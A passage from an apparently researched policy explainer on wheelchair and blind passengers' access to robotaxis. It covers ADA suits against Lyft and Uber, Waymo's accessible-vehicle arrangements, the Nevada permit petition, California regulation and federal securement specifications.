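Wheelchair users can also sue for reasonable modification, a claim that does not depend on the type of vehicle. They have taken such claims against ride-hailing companies to trial three times and lost each time.

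In the first case, wheelchair users wanted Lyft to provide WAVs in the San Francisco Bay Area and to meet waiting-time benchmarks that would have entitled it to state money. According to KQED, Judge William Alsup told their lawyer he had to wonder where the 65 vehicles in their plan would come from. He ruled for Lyft in September 2021. *Lyft Beats Wheelchair Users' ADA Claims After Bench Trial* (Simpson, 2021) reported that he found the change would be administratively burdensome. Alsup called the request "a performance standard" rather than a concrete proposal, because Lyft would have had to work out how to meet it by trial and error.

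The second case involved three users of electric wheelchairs who asked Uber to "turn on" its WAV option in New Orleans and in Jackson, Mississippi. Uber relied on Alsup's ruling, but Seeborg (2022), in *Scott Crawford et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, would not extend it. The plaintiffs had pointed to methods Uber already used elsewhere, such as leasing schemes and contracts with commercial fleets, and did not have to specify which one Uber should use. Seeborg also rejected the defence of fundamental alteration, since Uber would still provide on-demand rides through its app.

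The plaintiffs lost because they had not shown that the change was reasonable. Their expert gave little support for his estimate of how many WAVs the two cities needed, or for his view that the service might cost Uber nothing extra. Uber had spent about $55 million on WAV service in 2021. The plaintiffs also alleged that Uber had acquired a new, inaccessible van, but that claim failed before trial.

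The third case, over Lyft's service in Westchester County, New York, has the fullest evidence. According to Westfair Online, the plaintiffs originally sought wait times similar to those of Lyft's standard service. At trial they instead proposed specific changes, such as asking all drivers whether they had a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), paying bonuses and giving WAV requests priority. Their strongest fact was that 527 WAVs on Lyft's platform had entered the county in a single month, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Lyft Access Trial Concludes, Verdict Weighs on Judge*.

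The trial judge gave no weight to the experts' estimates of how many of those drivers would take bookings. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Lowell v. Lyft, Inc* (2026), Lyft had once asked more than 26,000 drivers around Philadelphia and Delaware whether they had a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) and wanted to drive it. Fewer than 130 replied, and one went on to drive a WAV on the platform. In New York City, drivers who rented WAVs through a Lyft scheme spent 2% of their time on WAV rides. Lyft had never started WAV service anywhere without a legal requirement or a subsidy, which suggests that state and city rules have achieved more than the ADA.

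The appeals court upheld Lyft's win on 27 August 2026. It rejected the plaintiffs' arguments that the trial judge was wrong to make them prove their proposed changes would work, and that Lyft should have had to prove those changes would fundamentally alter its service. The decision binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but the two California rulings are not binding on other courts.

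Alsup raised the objection to trial and error, but Uber won for other reasons. A better-prepared plaintiff could therefore succeed, particularly against a company with a different business.

### Does the reasoning apply to a company that owns its fleet?

Much of the evidence that defeated the plaintiffs was about recruiting drivers, which a robotaxi company doesn't have to do. Uber and Lyft depend on drivers who choose their own cars, hours and neighbourhoods, whereas a robotaxi company chooses its vehicles and decides where to send them. The closest Lyft came to running its own fleet was paying a contractor by the hour for WAVs and drivers. The trial judge in *Lowell* found this more reliable than using independent drivers, but expensive because Lyft paid whether or not anyone booked. A driverless WAV doesn't need a driver paid by the hour, and it can carry other passengers between wheelchair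 bookings.

A plaintiff could also propose, for example, that one in twenty of the company's next vehicles be accessible. A witness in *Lowell* put the cost of converting a minivan at about $25,000. For a fleet of 1,000, converting 50 would cost $1.25 million. If each vehicle gave 20 rides a day for five years (again, invented figures), that would be about 3.4 cents a ride. Converting a vehicle full of sensors would cost more than converting a minivan, and the company would have to test it again. But even at ten times the price, it would be about 34 cents a ride. A court could still find this unreasonable if few people used the service, though the company would need better evidence than Lyft's difficulty in finding drivers.

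The company's best defence is the taxi rule's provision that no provider must buy vehicles other than automobiles in order to have accessible ones. That seems to rule out an order to buy WAVs. Under the regulations, the Transportation Department's rules also prevail over the Justice Department's where the two seem inconsistent. The plaintiff could reply that Congress put the duty to make reasonable modifications in the statute, and that a regulation can't cancel it. She could also avoid the problem by asking the company to hire WAVs from another operator, since the provision is about purchases.

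The rule against trial and error is likely to be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than it was in the ride-hailing cases. Uber and Lyft already ran WAV services in other cities, so nobody doubted that a driver could load and fasten a wheelchair. Against a robotaxi company, the plaintiff would need to show a method that works without a driver. The Congressional Research Service warns that the rule may make cases about novel technology difficult for plaintiffs, because they have to propose solutions that nobody has yet developed. Seeborg's approach would be more generous to plaintiffs, because it lets the company choose the method, but the plaintiffs in his case could point to methods that Uber was already using.

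A plaintiff could avoid most of these difficulties by suing for access to human-driven wheelchair-accessible vehicles, booked through the robotaxi company's own app at the same fare. Uber and Lyft have operated this kind of service for years, and the company would not have to buy any vehicles. Before suing, the plaintiff would have to ask the company for the change and be refused. She would also need evidence of local supply and cost, which the Westchester plaintiffs lacked. If she won, she would get a ride with a driver, while other customers could travel without one.

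## What do robotaxi companies offer wheelchair users now, and what have complaints achieved?

Someone who can't leave a power wheelchair can't ride in a driverless Waymo or Zoox vehicle. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, Waymo instead arranges a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) with a human driver. In Las Vegas it gives out the phone numbers of three cab firms, and Nevada law probably requires no more than that. In August 2026, a wheelchair user petitioned Nevada's regulator to halt Waymo's launch there, but Waymo opened to the public 19 days later.

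### What a wheelchair user can book

In San Francisco and Los Angeles, a wheelchair user turns on a setting in the Waymo app and then requests a trip much as other customers do. According to Waymo's help page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, a driver helps her in and out and secures her chair, and she can call the driver before the pickup. The driver can't stay with her for long afterwards, for example to sign her in at a hospital. In Phoenix, she has to call Waymo's support line to have someone order the vehicle.

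For Las Vegas, Waymo lists the phone numbers of Nellis Cab, Deluxe Cab and Western Cab Company. Riders make their own bookings with these companies, which compete with Waymo for passengers. Waymo's page listed no other cities in October 2026, although Las Vegas had become its fifteenth US city a month earlier (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*).

| Company | Where | Ride for someone who stays in a power wheelchair | Who drives |
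|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | San Francisco, Los Angeles | WAV through the Waymo app | A person |
| Waymo | Phoenix | WAV through Waymo's support line | A person |
| Waymo | Las Vegas | Phone numbers of three cab firms | The cab firm's driver |
| Waymo | Eleven other cities | None listed | – |
| Zoox | Las Vegas | None in its own vehicle | – |
| Tesla | Las Vegas area (approved August 2026) | Accessible vehicle in development, no date | – |
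| Uber, including its subsidiary Aviari | Las Vegas area | No accessible driverless vehicle announced | – |

Zoox has charged for rides in Las Vegas since August 2026. Its purpose-built vehicle can't accommodate wheelchairs, according to Streetsblog, a transport news site. The Nevada Independent reports that Zoox has approval to put up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels on the road over two years, so it will probably add many more.

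Uber has more to build on because it already offers wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) with human drivers in several large cities. On 2 December 2026, it began matching riders in Las Vegas with Motional's driverless cars. Focal News' *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) lists four ride types that can be matched with a robotaxi, and WAV isn't one of them.

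Waymo's help page gives no waiting times for its wheelchair service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies in the state's pilot programmes to report how many rides in wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) customers requested, how many the company fulfilled, and how many it missed because no WAV was available. Another of the commission's lists of required data includes the number of WAVs in service. But Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports on paid rides, and the commission has posted those reports with the disputed fields blacked out.

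Outsiders who compile the filings therefore know much more about ordinary rides than about wheelchair rides. Platform Aeronaut counts about 1.35 million Waymo trips in California in June 2026, up from 189,000 two years earlier, but its monthly table has no column for wheelchair rides. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of trip requests in the last quarter of 2025. The commission could publish the same percentage for WAV requests without revealing anything about how the cars drive. Comparing the two figures would be a quick test of whether wheelchair users get a comparable service.

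### Why the driverless cars have no ramps

Waymo says it has not identified an electric vehicle that is fully wheelchair-accessible and can also take its equipment. A spokesperson said this to a committee of the District of Columbia Council in July 2026, according to Girnus (2026), in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*. In 2022, another representative told New Mobility that Waymo was "focused on building a driver, not a vehicle".

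Converters usually make a minivan accessible by lowering its floor, which is hard to do in most electric cars because their batteries are there. But Waymo chose to run electric cars, and the problem would be smaller if it made an exception for some of its fleet. In 2022 May Mobility, a Michigan company, began running self-driving Toyota hybrid minivans in Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Some had wheelchair ramps, and each had an employee on board. The service showed that a self-driving vehicle can have a ramp, but not how to secure a wheelchair without staff.

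Waymo plans to equip tens of thousands of vehicles a year, so its customers might also expect it to have some influence over what carmakers build, whereas a small taxi firm has to choose from what is on sale. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch and still did not make room for a passenger seated in a wheelchair. A lack of suitable cars is therefore at best part of the explanation.

Waymo's next vehicle probably won't help wheelchair users. By July 2026, the company was testing the Hyundai IONIQ 5, a conventional electric car, with a specialist on board. The federal purchasing rule would almost certainly treat it as an automobile, so Waymo could buy any number without making any of them accessible.

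Tesla has said it is developing a driverless vehicle for wheelchair users, but has not said when it will be ready. Kelsey Brickl, the advocate who brought the Nevada petition, told Streetsblog she had asked Tesla for a timeline and received no answer. She still gave the company some credit for stating a plan, which was one reason she directed her petition at Waymo.

### The Nevada petition

Brickl lives in New York and uses a power wheelchair that weighs 388 pounds. In 2026 she was planning a trip to Las Vegas and needed a ride from the airport to her hotel. One private transport company quoted $373 each way, then hung up when she asked why it cost so much more than an ordinary SUV. Another charged $254 one way but couldn't take a wheelchair over 300 pounds. She and her husband booked a suite at a different hotel because it came with the option of a $1,000 "VIP arrival experience" that included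 the transfer.

Waymo wasn't yet carrying the public in the city, so it didn't cause any of this. But Brickl's experience shows how little accessible transport there was for Waymo to refer people to.

In 2017, the Nevada legislature passed section 706B.180 of the Nevada Revised Statutes (*Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*), which requires a robotaxi company to adopt a policy against discrimination, including disability discrimination. The company must also let each passenger indicate that she needs a wheelchair-accessible driverless vehicle. If it can't provide one, it "must direct the passenger to an alternative provider or means of transportation" that is accessible, "if available".

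A company can comply with this section without owning an accessible vehicle, so Streetsblog overstates the duty when it describes it as one to provide accessible vehicles on request. The section sets no maximum wait or fare for the alternative ride and does not require the company to check that the other provider can lift a 388-pound chair. If no accessible cab is available, the duty seems to disappear.

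A neighbouring section bars robotaxi companies from charging a passenger more for "transportation services" because of a physical disability. But the chapter defines those services as rides in a fully autonomous vehicle, so the section does not protect a passenger whom Waymo sends to a cab firm if the cab costs more.

Waymo applied for its permit in June 2026. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) gave people with "a direct and substantial interest" until 16 July to file protests. On 20 August the authority's commissioners voted unanimously to approve Waymo, Tesla and Aviari. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) capped the fleets in the first year at 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. Together the companies can run up to 7,000 vehicles in the county that includes Las Vegas, and state law does not require any of them to be wheelchair-accessible.

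The approvals required each company to comply with "applicable requirements" on accessibility before it carried passengers, and the authority's staff had to verify this before issuing the permit. A spokesperson confirmed to Girnus that accessibility was one of the items to settle before the final permit, but did not say what would settle it.

Brickl filed her emergency petition on 26 August. She asked the authority to add her to Waymo's case, reconsider the approval, and pause the launch until the company showed how it would serve people like her. At the time, Waymo had no contract with an accessible provider in Nevada, according to Streetsblog, and said only that it intended to follow state law.

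The authority replied that people who were not parties to a case could not challenge its decision with the agency, and that any challenge "would have to be brought through a judicial petition". Brickl called this circular. She said that Nevada law lets people with a direct and substantial interest intervene, and that her disabilities made it unrealistic for her to conduct emergency litigation across the country. Streetsblog reported that state law allows petitions for reversal within 15 days of a decision, and that the authority did not explain why this did not apply.

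Both accounts could be right if only parties have the 15-day right. In that case, Brickl's mistake was missing the July deadline. But the notice that set the deadline was one page long and did not mention accessibility, and few wheelchair users check the Nevada authority's dockets for new applications. A visitor from New York would have been especially unlikely to see the notice.

Brickl also argued that the authority was breaking federal law by approving a service that excluded her. The closest precedent is against her. In *Noel v. New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the commission did not violate Title II of the ADA by licensing taxis that wheelchair users couldn't enter, because private companies provided the rides. The decision doesn't bind courts in Nevada, but a judge there would probably take it seriously.

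Waymo began public rides on 14 September, initially around the Strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). By late October, its help page listed the three cab numbers. The statute already required Waymo to direct passengers somewhere, and the authority's staff were already supposed to check, so the petition may not be why the numbers appeared. The petition's clearest effect was to get reporters to ask Waymo about its plan, which it had not previously had to explain in public.

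A complaint about an actual ride might do better than a challenge to the permit. Suppose a wheelchair user asks Waymo for a ride and calls all three cab firms, but none can carry her chair. She can report this without being a party to any proceeding. The statute requires Waymo to show customers how to contact the authority and to keep a record of every complaint for at least three years. The authority can inspect those records during an investigation, and it can fine a company or suspend its permit. The words "if available" would make her complaint harder, because Waymo could say that it directed her to every accessible provider there was.

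She might also have a claim that the ADA requires Waymo to let her book human-driven WAVs through its app. Waymo already does this in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which would help her show that it is workable, but she would still need evidence of supply and cost in Las Vegas.

### What other states and cities require

California requires more paperwork than Nevada but doesn't require more wheelchair-accessible vehicles. A company that charges for driverless rides must have a passenger safety plan. The rule quoted in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) requires the plan to cover topics such as how passengers find the right car and how they reach the company during a ride. The company must make these measures accessible to all passengers, including those with limited mobility or impaired vision. The requirement concerns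 the safety of people who ride, so a company can meet it with cars that a power wheelchair can't enter.

On 14 August 2026 the commission's staff approved Waymo's latest plan, which covered a much larger area and added the Ojai. They considered only whether the plan was complete.

Uber and Lyft have heavier duties in California because the state classes them as "transportation network companies". Robotaxi services fall outside this class, according to a passing remark in the approval. Transportation network companies make quarterly payments to a fund for accessible transport, and can deduct spending on improving their own wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) service. For the third quarter of 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission let Uber deduct $2.05 million, including about $550,000 for San Francisco. A company can earn an exemption in a particular area, partly by meeting response-time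 benchmarks on 80% of its completed WAV trips for four quarters in a row.

Disability advocates objected to the word "completed". Streetsblog's *The controversy over how to regulate wheelchair service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) explains that the statute refers to trips that customers request. If 100 wheelchair users request a ride, 50 get one, and 40 of those rides arrive on time, the company scores 80% on completed trips but 40% on requested trips.

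No equivalent of even this weaker test applies to robotaxis. Waymo must report its WAV numbers, but the state sets no benchmark for those numbers.

The commission could change that in its open rulemaking on driverless passenger service, R.25-08-013. The proposed order to start it, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*, has headings on unaccompanied children, shared rides, customer support, purpose-built vehicles and airports, but none on wheelchair access. The commission's staff consider the rulemaking the right place for policy objections, so an advocate who wants a benchmark would have to ask for one there, most naturally under purpose-built vehicles or customer support.

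Wheelchair access helped to stop a Waymo-backed bill in 2026 that would have authorised driverless vehicles in Minnesota. The bill failed in a House committee after members could not agree on amendments. One amendment would have required wheelchair-accessible options, according to Wheelchair Travel's *News Roundup*, and a rival Democratic bill was stricter. The failure kept driverless taxis out of the state without giving wheelchair users a new service, but it showed that legislators have some leverage while a company still needs their permission. Nevada gave up that leverage in 2017, before any company had applied.

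Cities have less power than states. Nevada's statute restricts what local governments can impose on robotaxi companies. In California, a San Diego transit agency argued that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their areas. Waymo replied that the commission had already considered and rejected this. Wheelchair Travel argues that laws in several states that bar local ride-hailing rules now shield robotaxis from accessibility requirements.

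Portland, Oregon, may be an exception. When the city welcomed Waymo in 2026, the legal advocacy group Disability Rights Oregon called on the City Council to hold the company to its promises. Its *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* calls the announcement an "exciting step", provided that accessible options are "a guarantee, not just a PR talking point".

### Why disabled people disagree about robotaxis

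Blind people's organisations are among Waymo's most reliable supporters. The California commission received 29 letters in favour of the company's latest expansion, including letters from the National Federation of the Blind of California, LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the Foundation Fighting Blindness. In a statement Waymo published in June 2026, James Brown, who leads the federation in Tennessee, said that until Waymo, "every ride I have ever taken in my life has depended on someone else". Waymo chose to publish that statement, but the letters to the regulator suggest that the support is genuine.

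The Justice Department sued Lyft on 9 November, seeking $53 million for passengers whom drivers had allegedly turned away because they had service dogs or folding wheelchairs (Justice Department, 2026). *Lyft lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lyft disputes the allegations. A driverless car has no driver to refuse a dog. Raul Gallegos, the federation's vice president in Texas, made this point when he said that blind riders could hail a Waymo "with confidence" and bring their guide dogs.

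People with other conditions benefit too. The Epilepsy Foundation's Texas branch supports Waymo on behalf of people whose seizures limit their driving. A wheelchair user who can move to a car seat and fold her own chair also benefits, because there is no driver to refuse her. If she needs someone to lift the chair, she may be worse off than in a taxi.

Brickl told Girnus that she was sure the cars were great for blind riders, but asked "what about who you're deliberately excluding?" She began her campaign when she noticed Waymo using words such as "mobility" and "accessibility" in its marketing. She says she doesn't object to driverless vehicles in general.

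Blind people and wheelchair users aren't neatly on opposite sides of this disagreement. *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!* (Heuser, 2024) draws on eight interviews with representatives of disability organisations in California and nationally. Some opposed regulation, and many of these had worked well with robotaxi companies or expected the companies to find disabled customers profitable. Others thought the cars would stay inaccessible unless the state set standards. Those who wanted regulation gave priority to wheelchair-accessible robotaxis or an equivalent service, and Heuser concluded that wheelchair access was a shared priority across the disability community. Eight interviews can't show how common each view is, but they suggest that a demand for ramps need not divide disabled people.

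Blind people and wheelchair users have different interests in timing. A blind person gains from every new city that Waymo enters, but someone who uses a power wheelchair gains nothing directly from the expansion and has less bargaining power once the permit is granted. A blind organisation that writes in support of a permit without asking for ramps helps the company get past the point at which a regulator could most easily require them.

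### Are accessible taxis disappearing?

Brickl also argues that robotaxis will take away transport that wheelchair users already have. This is plausible because most customers of a cab with a ramp don't use wheelchairs, and their fares help pay for the vehicle. If those customers switch to robotaxis, the cab firm earns less from the vehicle and may not replace it.

In Las Vegas, Waymo refers wheelchair users to the firms it competes with for fares. If that competition led them to scrap their accessible cabs, Waymo would have no one to refer people to, and the words "if available" would excuse Waymo. The Nevada Transportation Authority could do little to prevent this, since it regulates taxis only outside the county that includes Las Vegas.

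There is little evidence that this is happening. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee told the California commission that Waymo would hurt the taxi industry, but the commission's summary of their protests contains no figures on accessible cabs. Staff didn't assess the argument because they treated competition with taxis as outside the scope of their decision. Waymo grew sevenfold in California over two years, and some of its passengers must have come from taxis, but that doesn't show how many accessible cabs there were before or after.

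Streetsblog also argues that transit agencies are losing fares they need to pay for accessible service, citing studies that found about half of trips with companies such as Waymo and Uber replace more sustainable modes. Some advocates Heuser interviewed shared this worry. Agencies must still provide accessible buses and paratransit however many passengers they lose, so the likelier harm is less frequent service for all passengers, not only those with no alternative.

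Brickl's trip suggests that accessible rides in Las Vegas were scarce and expensive before Waymo arrived. That makes the remaining rides more important, but it also means that a later shortage might not be caused by robotaxis. A fair test would compare the number of accessible cabs, and the waits for them, in similar cities with and without robotaxis, starting before the launch.

Nevada could collect part of this evidence through the annual reports that robotaxi companies must file by 15 May. Waymo's first should arrive in 2027. The authority can decide by regulation what the reports contain, so it could ask how many passengers said they needed an accessible vehicle, where the company sent them, and how many got a ride.

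## Who guides, secures and helps a passenger when there is no driver?

In a driverless taxi, an app, recorded sounds and remote support agents do much of the guiding that drivers used to do, but they can't give physical help. When a passenger needs someone to strap down her wheelchair or lift a folded one into the boot, the company still has duties to her but has nobody at the kerb to carry them out.

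Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the filing that contains its passenger safety plan for California, gives the fullest public description of the substitutes for a driver. It is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of which features exist than of how well they work.

### Finding the car

A blind passenger trying to find her driverless car has to rely on the general duties of effective communication and reasonable modification, as she would with a taxi. Before she books, Waymo's app warns her if she will have to walk far. It then gives turn-by-turn walking directions with sound and vibration. Once the car has stopped, she can make it play a chime or honk its horn. If she still can't find it, a support agent can look through the car's cameras, talk her towards it and delay its departure.

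These features can still leave her short of the door. A phone's location can be off by several metres among tall buildings, and a chime won't warn her about a bicycle lying across the pavement. The agent may detect the bicycle, but only if a camera has it in view.

Waymo also has a setting that reduces walking, which matters to anyone who can't easily cross a road. On its *Accessibility features* help page, Waymo tells riders that the setting "will ensure" a pickup on their side of the street. In the plan it filed with the regulator, Waymo claims only that the setting makes a stop on the opposite side "much less likely". The second claim is probably the safer one for a blind rider to rely on.

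Disabled riders may also need longer to reach the car. Knight's *Transportation Accessibility*, a Justice Department slide presentation, lists adequate time to get on and off among transport operators' duties. In 2021 the department settled with Uber over waiting fees for riders whose disabilities slowed them down. According to the Congressional Research Service, the settlement provided several million dollars to more than 65,000 users, and riders can now certify in advance that they need more time. A robotaxi company could cause the same harm without charging a fee if it programmed its cars to leave after a fixed wait. Waymo's riders can ask for a delay, but a blind rider then has to contact support while still searching for the car.

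### Boarding with a ramp or lift

These features don't help a passenger who can walk to the car but needs an arm to hold while she lowers herself into the seat. Someone who stays in her wheelchair needs a ramp or lift. The federal specifications for ramps and lifts apply to buses and vans that must be accessible, so they would apply to any van a robotaxi company bought to satisfy the purchasing rule.

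The Code of Federal Regulations' *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) Accessibility Specifications for Transportation Vehicles* (1991) bases a ramp's maximum slope on how far the vehicle's floor is above a six-inch kerb. If the floor is 8 inches above the kerb, the limit is 1 in 8, so the ramp must extend 64 inches. At 10 inches, the limit is 1 in 12 and the ramp must extend 120 inches. Even the shorter ramp, with a 48-inch wheelchair lined up at its end, needs more than nine feet of clear pavement.

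A human driver looks for a gap between the trees and bins to stop beside, and moves up a few feet if he has misjudged it. Waymo's software chooses stopping places based on factors such as open kerb space, other road users and parking law. To serve wheelchair users, it would also have to measure the pavement beside the car.

Lifts are harder to automate than ramps under the present specifications, so a ramp is the easier choice for a vehicle without staff. A lift's controls must require "continuous manual pressure by the operator", so that the lift stops when the operator lets go. The specifications put no such condition on ramps. A passenger with good use of her hands could perhaps hold the lift button herself, but one who steers her wheelchair with her chin could not. A manufacturer can ask regulators to approve a different design that gives equal or better access, and they decide these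 requests case by case.

### Fastening the wheelchair

Federal guidance hosted by NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, describes a securement system in which one part holds the wheelchair, and a seat belt and shoulder harness hold the person. On most buses and vans, a driver secures the wheelchair by hooking straps to its frame and tightening them, and the seat belt can't replace those straps.

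The wheelchair securement system must keep an occupied wheelchair from moving more than two inches in any direction in normal driving. In vehicles weighing up to 30,000 pounds when loaded, it must also withstand a forward force of 5,000 pounds. That is about 13 times the weight of the 388-pound wheelchair used by Kelsey Brickl, who brought the Nevada petition.

The system must also be either automatic or "easily attached" by someone who knows the equipment and has "average dexterity". This test is based on a trained helper, so straps can pass it even if no wheelchair user could reach them. A vehicle without staff therefore needs an automatic system unless its passengers bring helpers, and the company can't require them to.

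Automatic docking replaces the straps with a device in the vehicle that locks onto the wheelchair when the passenger rolls into place. A signal then confirms that the wheelchair is secure. Many of these devices need a matching fitting on the wheelchair. An installer can match the two for someone who drives her own van, but taxi customers arrive with different kinds of wheelchair. DREDF's *Comments Submitted Concerning Removing Barriers to Transit Bus Automation* (2018), from a disability-rights law and policy centre, listed standards for mobility devices among the questions that regulators needed to settle.

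In a rear-facing system, the passenger backs up to a padded panel that stands between her and the front of the vehicle and takes most of the load in hard braking. Federal rules specify a panel 18 inches wide that extends from 38 to 56 inches above the floor, and they still require a device to secure the wheelchair itself. Quantum, made by Q'Straint, is an automatic station of this type. DREDF wanted the Access Board to review its cost, maintenance, quality and safety.

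Rear-facing systems suit city buses better than cars. The U.S. Access Board says a consortium of transport research centres urged it to restrict them to large or slow vehicles, and that it revised its guidelines in response. But as of August 2026, the Transportation Department's binding rule still allowed them in vehicles of 22 feet or less. A robotaxi company could therefore comply with the law by using a system that safety researchers advised against for small, fast vehicles.

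Neither system fastens the belt. DREDF asked whether wheelchair users could reach the belts and the controls for automatic securement. It also explained that an operator may require a wheelchair user to wear a belt only if it requires everyone to wear one. Waymo reminds all its riders to buckle up, and its agents may call those who don't. If a company required belts for everyone, it could require them for wheelchair users too, and a passenger who can't put on her own belt would then need an exception or a helper.

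Software could create another obstacle, because a cautious engineer would probably stop the vehicle from moving until it detected that the latch was secure. But 49 CFR 37.165, as reproduced by ILRU, forbids an operator to turn a passenger away because its system can't secure her wheelchair satisfactorily. The operator may recommend that she move to a vehicle seat but may not require it. A driver can strap in an oddly shaped wheelchair as well as possible and drive gently, but a car that wouldn't start would leave her at the kerb, which the rule prohibits.

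Paragraph (f) of the same section requires personnel to help with securement, ramps and lifts "where necessary or upon request". The Federal Transit Administration's *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) mentions only the first condition, "when necessary". The request condition matters because a passenger who doesn't trust an automatic latch can still ask for a person's help, even if the system makes that help unnecessary.

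The agency left open whether a bus with no attendant can be accessible, and is leading research on the question. Its answers on two other points are firmer, though none of its answers has legal force. Pilots that carry the public get no blanket exemption from the ADA. A shuttle that riders hail through an app still counts as a fixed-route service if it runs on a fixed route, so a public operator must make every vehicle accessible.

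The Federal Transit Administration had described much the same problem four years earlier in *Accessibility in Transit Bus Automation* (2022), which summarises Report 0228. For that report, the Volpe Center, a federal transport research institute, reviewed pilot projects and research on boarding, securement and wayfinding. It found that accessible automated buses were still prototypes and that the pilots relied heavily on onboard attendants. The center didn't test securement systems itself, and it called for better data on how disabled passengers use automated services.

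An older project near Phoenix enrolled people likely to need a driver's help. Valley Metro, the regional transit agency, added Waymo's cars to RideChoice, a programme that subsidises taxi and ride-hailing trips for people who qualify for paratransit or are aged 65 and over. The Federal Transit Administration's *Transit Automation Research* lists the evaluation as Report 0198, dated August 2021. RideChoice was a kerb-to-kerb service, so the project was better suited to studying who would use the cars than how passengers might get help between the car and the door.

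The federal specifications include several of the measurements a securement trial needs, such as how far the wheelchair moves, how much force the latch withstands and which common wheelchairs fit. The trial should also count how many passengers can secure the wheelchair and fasten the belt without help. If many can't, the vehicle will still need staff, even if the latch is strong.

### The ride

Once the car is moving, the main duty is effective communication. The table sorts the cues Waymo describes by how they reach the rider.

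| Event | Sight | Sound | Touch or phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right car arrives | Initials on the roof, name on the screen | Chime or horn, greeting by name | Door unlocks for the rider's phone |
| A seat belt is unfastened | Screen alert | Audio alert | None listed |
| The car slows or yields | Text of spoken updates | Optional fuller narration | None listed |
| A cyclist approaches the door | Visual alert | Audible alert | None listed |
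| A rider leaves a bag behind | None listed | Message from outside speakers | Phone notification |

A blind rider or a deaf rider can follow every event in the table, but a deafblind rider can follow only the first and the last. She may not know why the car has stopped, or that a cyclist is about to pass the door she is opening. She can still text with a support agent, because a phone's screen reader can send text to a braille display. Waymo already sends riders phone notifications about forgotten bags, so it could probably make a rider's phone vibrate when a cyclist approaches, although she would have only a second or two to react.

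Deaf passengers who don't hold the account can have trouble reaching support. The account holder can use the chat in the app, but everyone else has to use the support button on the car's screen, which opens a two-way voice connection. If a deaf woman is travelling on her husband's account and he falls ill, she would struggle to reach support unless she could get into his phone.

A rider with dementia might forget where she is going and press "Pull over", and the car would look for a safe place to stop and let her out. A human driver might notice that something was wrong and ask. Waymo's agents contact riders when the car's diagnostics indicate a problem, such as an unfastened belt, and are trained to help if they see an apparent medical event. A calm but confused passenger may not trigger either response.

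### Breakdowns and getting out

If a Waymo can't continue, staff can arrange a replacement car, contact the emergency services or send a roadside team. Most riders then have to change cars, which means a blind rider has to find the second car beside a road she didn't choose, and a wheelchair user first has to get her folded wheelchair out of the boot. Staff can move a stranded car remotely only at very low speed and in very limited circumstances, such as from a motorway lane to the hard shoulder.

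The specifications require an accessible van's lift to have an emergency method for lowering a passenger to the ground if the power fails. A driver can operate it on a staffed bus, but when a van has no staff, the passenger may have to wait on the lift, perhaps partway down, until the roadside team arrives.

At the destination, Waymo riders can ask the car to pull ahead to another stopping place, get walking directions from the app or ask an agent for help. A kind driver might do more, but a blind passenger who wants more help would have to claim it as a reasonable modification, as she would in a taxi.

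### The cases against Uber and Lyft

Passengers can't always count on human drivers either. In September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber in federal court in northern California. Its complaint, *United States of America v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025), alleges that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse people with service animals or folding wheelchairs. Michael May, who is blind, was waiting with his guide dog outside a San Francisco hotel when his driver arrived, drove past the entrance and cancelled the ride. Ryan Dour, who also has a guide dog, allows an extra 30 minutes for refusals whenever he has to use Uber.

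The National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million* also reports that, according to the complaint, drivers told the mother of a seven-year-old boy that his collapsible wheelchair wouldn't fit, and others called a deafblind woman's dog "filthy". According to the Congressional Research Service, some drivers allegedly refused to help with wheelchairs although they lifted other passengers' luggage.

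The department also alleges that Uber itself charged cancellation fees to people its drivers had turned away, capped the credits that could refund those fees, and failed to train or monitor its drivers properly. It is seeking $125 million for people who complained.

Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was a technology company, that the incidents were too few to show a pattern among so many drivers, and that it wasn't responsible for what drivers did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) rejected all three arguments on 5 March. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether Uber had discriminated. The case was still under way in April 2026.

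The Lyft suit, filed in the same court only weeks ago, in November, makes similar allegations, including that drivers denied people with mobility disabilities a front seat when they needed one. Besides the $53 million, the Justice Department wants an order making Lyft change its policies and train its staff and drivers. In ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026), James Rath, who is legally blind, says a driver left him at an airport in June because of his guide dog. He says Lyft followed up, with a $10 credit, only after he posted about it on social media. Lyft says it has long required drivers to take service animals and folding mobility devices, and that it removes some who refuse.

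### Which of these problems would a driverless car solve?

Removing the driver would end many of the alleged refusals and all the insults from drivers. Waymo accepts service animals without notice or paperwork and gives riders extra time to settle them.

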